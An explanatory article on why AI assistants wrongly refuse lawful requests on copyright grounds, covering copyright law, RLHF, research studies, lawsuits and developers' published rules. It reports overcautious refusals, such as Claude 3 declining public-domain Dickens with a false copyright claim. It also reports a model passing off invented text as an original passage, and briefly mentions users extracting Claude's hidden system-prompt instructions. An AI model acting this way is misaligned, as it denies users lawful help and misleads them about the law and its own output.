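# False copyright refusals: why AI assistants decline lawful creative requests

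## What is a false refusal on copyright grounds?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes refuse requests on copyright grounds. A user might ask for the words of a book or a song, or for a story about somebody else's characters, and the assistant replies that it cannot help because the material belongs to someone else. Some of these refusals are justified, but a refusal is false when the assistant could lawfully and properly have done what the user asked.

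*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study of how language models handle protected and unprotected texts, opens with an example. A user asked Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic released in 2024 and has since replaced, for the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Claude 3 apologised and declined, saying the passage would be "a direct copy of copyrighted material", and offered a short summary instead. Dickens published the novel in 1859, and it is no longer under copyright in any country. In the study's experiments, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the family, also refused at least three quarters of the prompts for public-domain books and poems.

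### What copyright covers

In the United States, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, copyright protects an original work as soon as the author fixes it in some lasting form, such as a written page or a recording, and no registration is needed. Only the copyright owner may then reproduce the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and prepare derivative works, which are new works based on it, such as a sequel, a translation, or a film adaptation. Because the owner controls derivative works, fan fiction raises a copyright question even when it copies no sentence of the original.

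Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas. For example, copyright may protect a novel about a romance in space, but anyone else may write their own story about one, according to Stanford University's *Copyright Basics FAQ*. Copyright doesn't protect facts, titles, names or short phrases either. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by computer scientists and lawyers in Germany, points out that European law also leaves ideas unprotected. A user who asks for a new story about an orphan at a school for magicians has, so far, asked only for an unprotected idea.

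Copyright also expires. In the United States, it lasts for the author's life plus seventy years for works created from 1978 onwards. Works made for hire and anonymous works get 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter. Different rules apply to works from before 1978, and copyright has expired on everything published in the United States before 1 January 1931. The European Union also protects works for seventy years after the author's death. Dickens died in 1870, so his novel is long out of copyright in both places. A work that copyright does not protect in a given country, usually because the term has expired, is in the public domain there, and anyone may copy all of it.

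The law permits some uses even of works that it still protects. In the United States the broadest permission is fair use, under which a court weighs four factors. The U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* takes them in turn:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Nonprofit and educational uses fare better than commercial ones, and so do "transformative" uses, which add something new and do not stand in for the original.
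2. The nature of the work. Copying from a novel or a song is harder to justify than copying from a technical article.
3. The amount and substantiality of the part taken, which covers its importance as well as its length.
4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

The commentary in WashU's *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* describes the fair use criteria as "in no case definitive or determinative". A short extract can be too much if it is the heart of the work, while some courts have found the use of an entire work fair. The Copyright Office knows of no number of words or lines that a person may always take without permission, which makes it hard to write a rule for a machine.

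The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) contains, in the words of its recitals, an "exhaustive enumeration" of copyright exceptions, from which member states may choose. The list includes quotation for criticism or review, and "caricature, parody or pastiche". Even a listed use must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Because the list is exhaustive, a European court has to find an exception that covers the use, whereas an American court can excuse a kind of use that no legislator thought of.

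### How an assistant learns to refuse

No lawyer reads the request before an assistant answers it. The answer comes from habits that the developer trained into the model, and a standard way to instil them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer, usually with written guidelines beside them. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any response a score. In the usual version the developer fits the scores so that the chance of raters preferring response A to response B is

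P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a wide gap means near certainty. The developer then adjusts the assistant, over many rounds, towards responses that score highly, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

None of these steps requires anyone to check when an author died. If raters preferred a polite refusal whenever a user asked for the opening of a recent bestseller, the assistant may learn to refuse all such requests, including one for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which differs only in the title. Liu and colleagues note that alignment, the training that fits a model's output to human expectations and rules, can lead it to refuse or summarise protected text, and may also cause "overprotection". They take this point from earlier work and do not test it. Mueller and colleagues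 found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often cited copyright when explaining what they would or would not quote, and concluded that the developers had trained them with copyright in mind. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is inferred from the models' outputs.

### Four outcomes and an uncertain middle

A request is either lawful or infringing, and the assistant either fulfils it or refuses it.

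| | Assistant fulfils the request | Assistant refuses the request |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful request | Proper help | False refusal |
| Infringing request | Infringement | Proper refusal |

Mueller and colleagues describe the two errors in terms borrowed from medical testing. A false positive is a refusal based on a problem that does not exist. A false negative is the output of a long stretch of protected text that the model should have withheld. Neither count is very informative alone, because an assistant could eliminate false negatives by refusing every request and false positives by refusing none.

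Both research teams sorted their requests by whether the book was protected by copyright or in the public domain. This makes for clean experiments, and public-domain books are the easiest case to judge because the whole text is free to use. But a request about a protected book can also be lawful. A reviewer who wants one sentence from a protected novel, or a comedian who wants a parody of it, may be making a lawful request, and a test that labels every request about that novel "should refuse" cannot detect when refusing is a mistake.

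Assistants do not always give their reasons, so it can be hard to tell whether a refusal was made on copyright grounds. In the sample labelled by Mueller and colleagues, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused 34.8% of prompts about public-domain books and cited copyright. It refused another 56.3% but gave some other reason or none. The researchers therefore put the model's false positive rate between 35% and 91%. They used the same prompts for protected books, which makes copyright a plausible reason for the second group of refusals too, but the outputs alone do not prove it.

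Competent lawyers would disagree about some requests, and the answer to others depends on where the user lives. Liu and colleagues collected 20 bestselling books that are under copyright in some countries but not others. They call it "debatable" whether a model should recite these books, and they leave the decision to users. An assistant that does not know the user's country can do little better than guess, and nobody can call its refusal false without settling which country's law applies.

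Length is another source of doubt. European copyright law has no general exemption for minor copying, so even a short extract from a novel is protected if it is original enough. A German law on online platforms does presume, under certain conditions, that users may post up to 160 characters of someone else's text. Mueller and colleagues presumed infringement above that length. The threshold is reasonable for an experiment, but it is little help in judging whether a particular 300-character quotation in a book review is lawful, and in many cases it would be. The review may also have a stronger legal defence than the assistant's reply, because the European quotation exception is meant for words quoted within a new text that discusses them, and an extract alone in a chat window does not clearly qualify.

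Which cases are doubtful also changes as the law develops. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues reported no consensus on what "pastiche" meant in EU law. According to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union defined it in April 2026 as a creation that evokes existing works, differs from them recognisably and enters into an artistic dialogue with them. The judgment makes it easier to call some previously arguable refusals false.

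Even the law on summaries, usually the safe option, is partly unsettled. Mueller and colleagues treat a summary as lawful because it takes ideas and not wording. But the same Court is considering a case about news answers from Google's Gemini chatbot. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, the Court's adviser thinks an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's expression that the user no longer needs to read the original. Merely reporting the facts would not infringe. The opinion concerns a special right of press publishers, not authors' copyright. It does not bind the judges, though they usually follow such opinions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Google AI chatbot’s use of press items may infringe copyright rules*.

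A refusal in this middle zone may be overcautious, and the user may reasonably be annoyed, but it should be counted separately from a refusal to recite Dickens.

### Refusals that do not look like refusals

Many refusals are harder to spot than a flat "I can't help with that" because the assistant gives the user something else. Mueller and colleagues labelled at least 260 outputs by hand for each model and each set of books, and their categories cover many ways of avoiding a request.

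The most common substitute in the examples is an unrequested summary, which Claude 3 offered in place of Dickens's opening. In a closer look at GPT-4 and Llama 2, about a tenth of the answers about protected books combined a refusal with a summary or similar material. Mueller and colleagues find that reasonable, and it is reasonable for a protected book, because the user gets some help without the assistant reproducing the text. But if the book is in the public domain, the same answer withholds the text the user asked for when there is no copyright to protect.

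An assistant may also shorten the text, giving a sentence where the user wanted a chapter. In a few cases, GPT-4 began a protected passage and stopped after a few words, and the researchers suspected a filter. Cutting off a public-domain text this way would be a partial false refusal, which the user might not notice if the fragment ended at a full stop. Supplying the whole text with a copyright warning is milder and is not a refusal, but if the work is free of copyright, the warning is wrong and may discourage the user from a lawful use.

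The worst substitute is invented text that the assistant passes off as the original. An example from Liu and colleagues shows how a copyright safeguard can cause this. They asked Llama 3 for the first 100 words of the first Harry Potter novel while using MemFree, a method that blocks word-for-word copying as the model writes. The result starts out close to Rowling's opening, then adds a "spoiled, fat, and lazy boy" and quarrels with the neighbours, neither of which she wrote there. A reader who did not know the book could not tell that these were invented. The request was for protected text, so some form of refusal was appropriate, but an honest refusal would have served the user better.

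However, an invented passage is weak evidence of copyright caution, because models also make up passages when they have not memorized the real ones. Mueller and colleagues tested an unfinished version of OpenGPT-X, a small European model that could hardly reproduce long passages from any book. It invented text in 67.6% of its labelled answers about public-domain books and never cited copyright in that sample. Before counting an invented passage as a disguised refusal, one would want to see the same model recite the real passage correctly with the safeguard switched off.

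### Law, policy and application

A user's complaint that an assistant wrongly cited copyright may be about the law, the developer's policy, or how the model applied that policy. Refusals are wrong in only some of these respects more often than such complaints imply.

The law permits the Dickens request, but the developer's policy might not. A company could decide that its assistant should never recite long passages from any book, old or new, because a blanket rule is simpler to enforce. A model that declined under that rule would be applying it correctly, and any fault would lie with the people who wrote the rule. The refusal would still be false from the user's side, because the only objection to the request is a copyright rule stricter than copyright law. Claude 3's explanation would be untrue under any policy, because the novel is not copyrighted.

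Or the policy might allow public-domain texts, and the model might have failed to recognise one. In outputs that Mueller and colleagues examined, GPT-4 sometimes stated the correct publication date of a public-domain book and claimed in the same answer that copyright protected it. A better list of publication dates would not have helped, because the model already had the right date and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

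The word "properly" in the definition covers objections unrelated to copyright. An explosives manual from 1890 is in the public domain, but an assistant may still have good reason not to recite it. If the assistant cites copyright, its explanation is wrong even though the refusal may be right.

A user sees only the reply, so they can't tell whether a refusal that cites copyright came from a strict rule the model followed or a generous one it misread. The developer would have to rewrite the rule if it was too strict, or retrain the model on the rule if the model misread it.

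## Why do AI developers accept some false refusals?

A developer that discovers a false refusal may have little reason to correct it. If Claude recites a protected song, the song's publisher can sue Anthropic, whereas a user who is refused a lawful parody loses some time and perhaps tries another assistant. If the user doesn't report the refusal, Anthropic may never learn that Claude made a mistake.

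To see how this imbalance works, suppose that fulfilling a certain kind of request has a probability p of producing an infringing output. Let L be what an infringing output costs the developer on average, and R what it costs the developer to refuse a lawful request. Fulfilling the request then costs pL on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)R, so refusal is cheaper for the developer when

p > R / (R + L).

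Suppose an infringing output costs the developer, on average, 99 times as much as refusing a lawful request (L = 99R). The developer then saves money by refusing every request with more than a 1% chance of infringing, even though nearly all the requests just above that threshold are lawful. The 99 is only an illustration. L is far smaller than the damages a court might award because most infringing outputs never lead to a lawsuit, and R grows if irritated users cancel their subscriptions. But R includes only the developer's loss, not the user's, so the developer will tend to refuse more requests than it would if it bore both.

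The music publishers suing Anthropic seek damages of up to $150,000 per work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic* (2026). They allege that Anthropic infringed 499 songs, which would put the maximum at nearly $75 million.

### Lawsuits over recited text

The publishers brought that case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, in October 2023. They allege that Claude gave their investigators identical or near-identical lyrics to songs such as "Roar" and "I Will Survive". They also say that Claude answered the request "write a song about the death of Buddy Holly" with the words of "American Pie". That request named no song and asked only for a new song about an unprotected idea. If the allegation is right, a developer can't prevent infringement just by refusing requests for named lyrics. It has to check what the model writes or make the model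 more cautious about songwriting in general.

Anthropic replied that it had always had guardrails against reciting lyrics and that any failure was "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'", according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The publishers say Anthropic added its copyright guardrails only after they sued.

The publishers and Anthropic settled part of the dispute at the end of 2024, without Anthropic admitting liability. Judge Eumi Lee had strongly recommended an agreement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024), and she made theirs a court order on 2 January 2025. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and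 apply consistent ones to future models. It may change them if the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". During the case, the publishers may write to Anthropic whenever they think Claude is reproducing all or part of their lyrics or creating derivative works from them. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain in detail how it will fix the problem or state clearly that it won't.

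No term of the agreement protects users whose requests are lawful. Anthropic can tighten the guardrails freely but may have to defend loosening them in court. The agreement's mention of derivative works affects creative requests because a publisher might call a song parody a derivative work while the user calls it fair use. Still, the agreement doesn't oblige Anthropic to refuse parodies. Allowing more of them would not obviously make the guardrails less effective, as long as no more infringing lyrics got through.

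The rest of the case is undecided. In March 2025, Judge Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the publishers' lyrics while the suit continued. She found the details of the proposed ban "elusive and poorly defined", according to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*. In October 2025, she let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Must Face Claims Over Users' Song-Lyric Infringement* (2025) reports. The publishers have since asked her to rule without a trial that both the training and the outputs infringed. The parties argued the motion on 21 October 2026, and she had not ruled three days later, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Atkins (2026) reports in *'I Can't Get An Answer'* that at another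 hearing, on 30 October, she complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* describes how ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the originals almost exactly in response to questions as simple as a request for a named song's lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims, prohibited further reproduction and awarded damages. ChatGPT had mixed some invented text into its answers, but the judges held that the songs were still recognisable. On that reasoning, a developer's filter has to catch near matches as well as exact ones, and near matches include some parodies.

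The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs because OpenAI designs and trains the models, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. It also treated the lyrics memorised inside the model as unlawful copies in themselves, so OpenAI would still be infringing even if ChatGPT refused to recite them. Refusals would make the infringement harder to prove, though, because the court relied on ChatGPT's answers to conclude that the model had memorised the songs. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright*. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues the judges misunderstood how models work and that its models store no retrievable copies of their training data.

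The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and filed a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI called this a rare bug and accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to produce it. The court has not yet decided whether those outputs infringe, but in 2025 it let authors in related cases pursue a claim over generated summaries and sequels. In October 2026, the *Times* and other news publishers opposed a request by OpenAI and Microsoft for judgment without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works they are suing over at 10.8 million.

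After a Supreme Court ruling involving the internet provider Cox, the *Times* dropped some of its claims that the defendants had contributed to infringement by others, according to Weld (2026), in *NY Times, Other News Orgs Reframe AI Claims In Wake Of Cox*. If American courts come to hold users responsible for most infringing outputs, developers will have less reason to refuse doubtful requests, but the Munich judgment gives them more reason to do so.

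### Safeguards as a legal defence

Developers also want courts to accept that training on protected works is lawful. That is easier to argue if the finished assistant doesn't reproduce those works, so developers have a reason to restrict outputs that has little to do with any particular song or article.

Twelve days after the music publishers sued, Anthropic (2023) described its approach as "copyright by design" in a filing to the U.S. Copyright Office. It trained Claude partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model chooses between possible answers by applying written principles, which included respect for copyright. Anthropic also removed duplicates from the training data, filtered outputs, prohibited infringement in its terms and closed the accounts of repeat infringers. In the filing, it argued that training was fair use and that the user who prompted an infringing output would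 generally be responsible for it. It defended the freedom to imitate an artist's style, but did not discuss lawful requests that its safeguards might block.

This approach helped Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors whose books it had used for training. In his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that the underlying models had memorised the books almost verbatim. But Anthropic had put filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors didn't allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. He ruled that the training was fair use. According to Barton's *CA District Court Rules That Copyrighted Content Used for Training AI is 'Fair Use'*, Alsup compared the case with Google Books, which copied whole books but showed searchers only snippets.

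Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors. He found that Meta's Llama models would reproduce no more than about fifty words from the authors' books, even under prompts designed to extract memorised text. But he warned that training would often not be fair use, mainly because a model can flood the market with competing works. A filter that stops a model from reproducing text does little to prevent this, since a new romance novel can compete with an old one without copying a sentence.

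Neither judge had to decide how strict a filter must be, or how many lawful requests it may block. Alsup also didn't decide when an output would make a developer liable, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out. But *From Books to Bots* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the absence of infringing outputs "central" to his finding of fair use and advises developers to adopt "robust output filtering and monitoring". A company that follows this advice can show a court every output it blocked, and no author will sue it for blocking too many.

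Guardrails can also deprive a plaintiff of evidence. MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked a court in August 2026 to dismiss claims by the same music publishers because their complaint contained no example of an infringing output. Anthropic pointed out that the publishers acknowledged its expanded guardrails.

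Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case, the best-known payment in this area. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the settlement was for acquiring and keeping pirated books. An output filter would not have prevented that, so the settlement is a poor guide to the cost of infringing outputs.

### What European law says about blocking too much

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined.

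In the copyright chapter, signatories promise appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against such uses in the documentation. The safeguards only have to prevent infringing reproduction, so the chapter gives signatories no reason to block lawful quotations, and they could reject an excessive filter as disproportionate. But signatories don't promise to keep lawful uses available, and the chapter's complaints procedure is for rights holders, not for users whose parodies an assistant has refused.

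EU law gives more protection to people who upload material to platforms such as YouTube. Under Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, such a platform is liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, it makes best efforts to block works that rights holders have identified. Article 17(7) adds that these efforts must not stop users from uploading lawful material, and it specifically protects quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Platforms must also give users a way to complain about wrongful blocking, and a human must review the decision.

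Poland challenged the blocking duty in *Poland v. Parliament* (C-401/19), arguing that it would force platforms to filter uploads and so violate freedom of expression. In April 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the duty, but only because of its safeguards. It held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The Court also noted that the duty to keep lawful uploads available, under Article 17(7), is stricter than the duty to block infringement, because it requires a result rather than only best efforts.

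No such duty applies to an ordinary AI assistant. Article 17 covers services that store large amounts of protected work uploaded by their users and give the public access to it, whereas an assistant writes a private reply. A site where users publish AI-generated songs or videos might qualify, but the duty would concern what users upload, not what the model agrees to generate. American law has no equivalent duty. Fair use is a defence for someone who copies, and it doesn't entitle anyone to a company's help with copying.

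There is a reasonable argument for treating refusals differently from upload filters. A filter keeps a finished parody from its audience, whereas after a refusal the user can still write the parody alone. A refusal is therefore a smaller restriction, but it grows as more people write with assistants, and it matters most to people who can't easily write without one.

### How wide should the safety margin be?

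Rights holders have good reasons to want assistants to err on the side of refusing. They can't see private conversations, so they depend on the developer to prevent infringement there. The music publishers took much of their evidence from Anthropic's internal records, which they obtained only by suing. According to their complaint, the term "lyric" appeared in more than 170,000 records of Claude's prompts and outputs over nine days in September 2023. Not all of those records involved infringement, but at that scale even a small failure rate would produce many infringing copies.

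The publishers also have a market to protect. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Claude's recitations compete with licensed sources of lyrics and that the publishers already license their lyrics to AI companies. News publishers can point to an internal message, quoted in Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*, in which the head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive".

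Pryor Cashman (2026), a law firm representing the recording industry and other music bodies, argues that AI-written songs harm the market even when they don't resemble the songs used in training. This argument concerns whether training is fair use. As a reason for refusals it would be too broad, because an assistant would have to decline original songwriting as well. Judge Lee questioned the publishers' claim that Claude's songwriting threatens their market, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence*. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* that she also suggested "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use.

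The objection to a wide margin is that a company's private rule can, in practice, prevent uses that the law allows. Courts work out the limits of fair use by deciding cases about existing works, and a parody that an assistant refuses to write may never exist. The publishers' motion quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as testifying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is illegal. He was probably speaking loosely, but a developer that applied his words literally would forbid every quotation from a modern book.

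OpenAI itself made this objection in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025). It told the British government that developers can teach models to refuse requests for protected text, but must calibrate these measures "to not over-block lawful uses", such as quoting one sentence from a book to teach a writing technique. It added that strict output filters "will restrict lawful responses". OpenAI had an interest in saying so, because it wanted a broad right to train on protected works and was offering reasonable measures against infringing outputs in return. But it also builds such safeguards, so its account of how they go wrong is credible.

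How much extra caution is justified depends on the request. When an assistant declines to print the full lyrics of "Roar", it protects a licensed market, and the user can find the words elsewhere in seconds. Refusing to print Dickens protects nobody's market, so it is excusable only if the developer has no practical way to tell Dickens from a living novelist. With parody, both the user and the rights holder have something real to lose, but under present law only the rights holder can make the developer pay for a mistake.

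## What do developers' rules say about other people's works?

Some AI developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. A published rule can help show whether a false refusal came from a strict policy or from a model that misapplied a reasonable one, but rules on copyright are often too short to settle the question. One example is the copyright rule in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

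### OpenAI's rule on creators

OpenAI (2024) released the first draft of the Model Spec on 8 May 2024. The draft had six rules that neither users nor developers building on OpenAI's models could override. One of them, "Respect creators and their rights", is a single sentence instructing the assistant to respect creators, "their work, and their intellectual property rights", but also to try to help the user.

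OpenAI illustrated the rule with two requests. If a user asks for the lyrics to a song, the assistant should answer, "Sorry, I can't help with that." If a user links to a 2020 news article and asks to see it, the assistant should reply that it can't bypass paywalls and ask what the user wants to know. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, called the two cases "importantly distinct". They are distinct because the assistant can still share the facts in the article, which nobody owns, but offers no alternative to the user who wanted the lyrics.

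The title of the lyrics example specifies a song "not in the public domain", so OpenAI presumably meant the assistant to treat older songs differently. But the request has only placeholders for the song and the artist, and no matching example shows a song whose copyright has expired. The rule therefore explains how to answer when a song is known to be protected, but not how to tell whether it is protected or what to do if it isn't.

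In another example in the draft, a developer tells the assistant that it works for a library and can output any book in full. A user then asks for the full text of *The Tale of the Four Clever Bunnies*, and the correct response is again "Sorry, I can't help with that." OpenAI used this example to show that a developer can't switch off the creators' rule. It gave no author or date for the book, whose title appears to be invented. A real library might hold a licence or offer only books that are out of copyright, but the example covers neither case. Anyone who treated it as a general rule would refuse to provide the full text of any book, even one that is out of copyright, such as *A Tale of Two Cities*.

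OpenAI intended the draft Model Spec partly as guidelines for the "researchers and data labelers" who create data for RLHF, so they may well have taken the rule as a pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) repeats the plan. OpenAI had not yet used the draft in that form, although it had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation. The published text therefore can't explain the refusals that Mueller and colleagues found in the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, though an unpublished earlier version of the rule might.

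The draft did protect one large group of lawful requests, those to transform or analyse text that the user has supplied, for example by translating or summarising it. Whatever the other rules, the assistant should "never refuse" these requests, and it should assume that the user has the right to supply the text. The exception covered only text that the user had pasted or uploaded, so giving the title of a book was not enough.

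### How the rule changed

In February 2025, OpenAI dedicated a new version of the Model Spec to the public domain, so anyone may copy its full rule on respecting creators. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists that rule at "Platform" level, which was then the highest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "Root" in September 2025 and placed it above the level of its own system messages. To relax a Root rule for a single product, OpenAI would now have to change the Model Spec, because an instruction in the system prompt can't override the rule.

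The rule's one sentence and the paywall example are unchanged in the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The lyrics example is a little more generous, as the assistant now says it can't provide "the full lyrics" and offers to analyse the song's main themes. OpenAI also added an example of a wrong answer, in which the assistant starts to print the song from the first verse.

The word "full" suggests that quoting part of a song might be acceptable. But the wrong answer breaks off after the label "Verse 1", so a reader can't tell whether the mistake was quoting a verse or quoting the whole song. The assistant's offer to analyze the song's themes doesn't settle this, because such an analysis need not include any lyrics.

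The friendlier reply probably reflects a general change in how OpenAI wants its models to refuse. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' published rules, quotes an older instruction to keep most refusals to one sentence, with an apology and a statement that the model can't help. A model that followed it might never tell the user that copyright was the problem. In September 2025, OpenAI replaced this instruction with "safe completion", which it expected to make responses near a safety limit more helpful and transparent.

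The 2025 passage on creators does not mention parody, fan fiction, quotation or criticism, and it mentions the public domain only in the title of the lyrics example. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates list no change to the creators' rule, but both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not list.

### The effect of a high rank

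OpenAI describes Root instructions as mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, cause physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority. The creators' rule is a Root instruction, so it has the same rank as the rules against helping to make biological weapons and producing sexual content involving minors. The general instruction to comply with applicable laws is one level lower.

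Under this ranking, a user who shows that a parody is legal has shown only that it satisfies the lower rule. The sensible reading is that intellectual property rights are whatever the law makes them, so a lawful parody can't violate them. But the sentence also requires respect for "creators" and "their work", and no statute defines that respect. A living novelist who hates fan fiction may find a lawful story disrespectful.

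When two Root principles conflict, the model should "default to inaction", which for a writing assistant usually means refusing. This default has limited relevance to copyright, because a user's request has only user-level authority and the creators' rule overrides any request it applies to. The default matters only when another Root principle supports the request. The exception for text that the user supplies is now a Root rule, but OpenAI has mostly settled its conflict with the creators' rule in advance. The exception explicitly covers "restricted" content, a category that includes the creators' rule. If a user pastes in a modern poem and asks for a translation, the assistant should normally translate it.

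But OpenAI has narrowed the exception. Under the 2024 text, the assistant should never refuse such tasks. Under the 2025 text, it should comply with "limited requests", use only material from the user's own input, and not supply missing parts. For example, if a user pastes half a poem, the assistant can translate that half but shouldn't provide the rest.

The "restricted" heading causes a more serious problem. Apart from the exception for supplied text, OpenAI allows no "contextual" exceptions for restricted content, such as informational or historical purposes. It also rules out a "good cause" exception for research or analysis. That makes sense for instructions to make a nerve agent, which are as dangerous in a history essay as anywhere else. But under copyright law, whether a use is lawful often depends on its purpose, so four lines that can be lawfully quoted in a review can infringe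 copyright when printed on a poster.

OpenAI may not have meant these words to apply to quotations. They could be read as restricting a text only when reproducing it would infringe someone's rights, in which case a lawful quotation would never need an exception. The passage is consistent with this reading but doesn't state it, so a cautious rater might not adopt it.

The assistant might resolve some doubtful cases by asking what the quotation is for. But OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour forbids the assistant to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, presumably because someone planning a crime would probably lie and other users might feel accused. If OpenAI's trainers apply the same principle to copyright, the assistant has to guess the quotation's purpose, even though the law depends on it.

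OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the preamble should help resolve any ambiguity in the rules. But the preamble supports both sides here, because its goals include empowering users and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". After the lawsuits over recited lyrics and articles, a cautious reader would probably give more weight to protecting OpenAI.

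### A missing example

OpenAI says the examples in its Model Spec usually pair a good answer with a bad one, often for a hard request near an important boundary. It says they are also meant to help the public tell whether a model's behaviour is "a bug or a feature". But the examples for the creators' rule are both easy cases, a request for all the lyrics of a protected song and a request to get round a paywall. Someone whose assistant has refused to quote two lines of a song can't tell from either example whether the refusal was a mistake.

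The privacy rule, which comes immediately afterwards, is much better at showing that a model can break it by refusing too much. A user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, and OpenAI marks a refusal to share "private information" as a violation. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, refusing is correct. The creators' rule has no example of a wrongful refusal. OpenAI could add a short one in which a user asks for the opening of a Dickens novel and the assistant wrongly declines.

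The lack of such an example also makes it harder to check whether models follow the rule. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. These are overall scores, and the published text gives no separate figure for creators' rights. Such a figure might not tell us much, since the test averages fewer than three prompts per point. And if the written rule contains only refusals, a model could appear to comply perfectly by refusing every request involving somebody else's work.

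### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help infringe them, but also to recognise that most engagement with existing works, such as analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate and valuable.

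Both companies tell their models to respect creators, but only Anthropic names lawful uses beside the prohibition, which gives a model or rater reading the passage a reason to comply as well as a reason to refuse. The word "most" also encourages Claude to start from the assumption that a request involving an existing work is probably fine. Anthropic left intellectual property out of the constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions, which covers such things as weapons of mass destruction. Claude is instead supposed to weigh creators' rights against other values, including creative expression.

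The passage leaves a lot to judgement, since it doesn't define a brief quotation or tell Claude how to recognise a parody. Claude also may not follow it. Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced, complied with an average of 84% of Anthropic's principles. But those principles came from the company's 2023 constitution, so the result doesn't show whether Claude follows the newer passage.

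Claude's system prompts have at times been much stricter than this. In May 2025, users got the newly released Claude 4 models to print instructions for web search that were not in the main system prompts Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps. According to the extracted text, Claude could use at most one quotation from a search result in each answer, and it had to be shorter than fifteen words. Claude also had to avoid long summaries that could replace the original. It could not reproduce song lyrics in any form, even if they appeared in the search results, and had to offer facts about the song instead.

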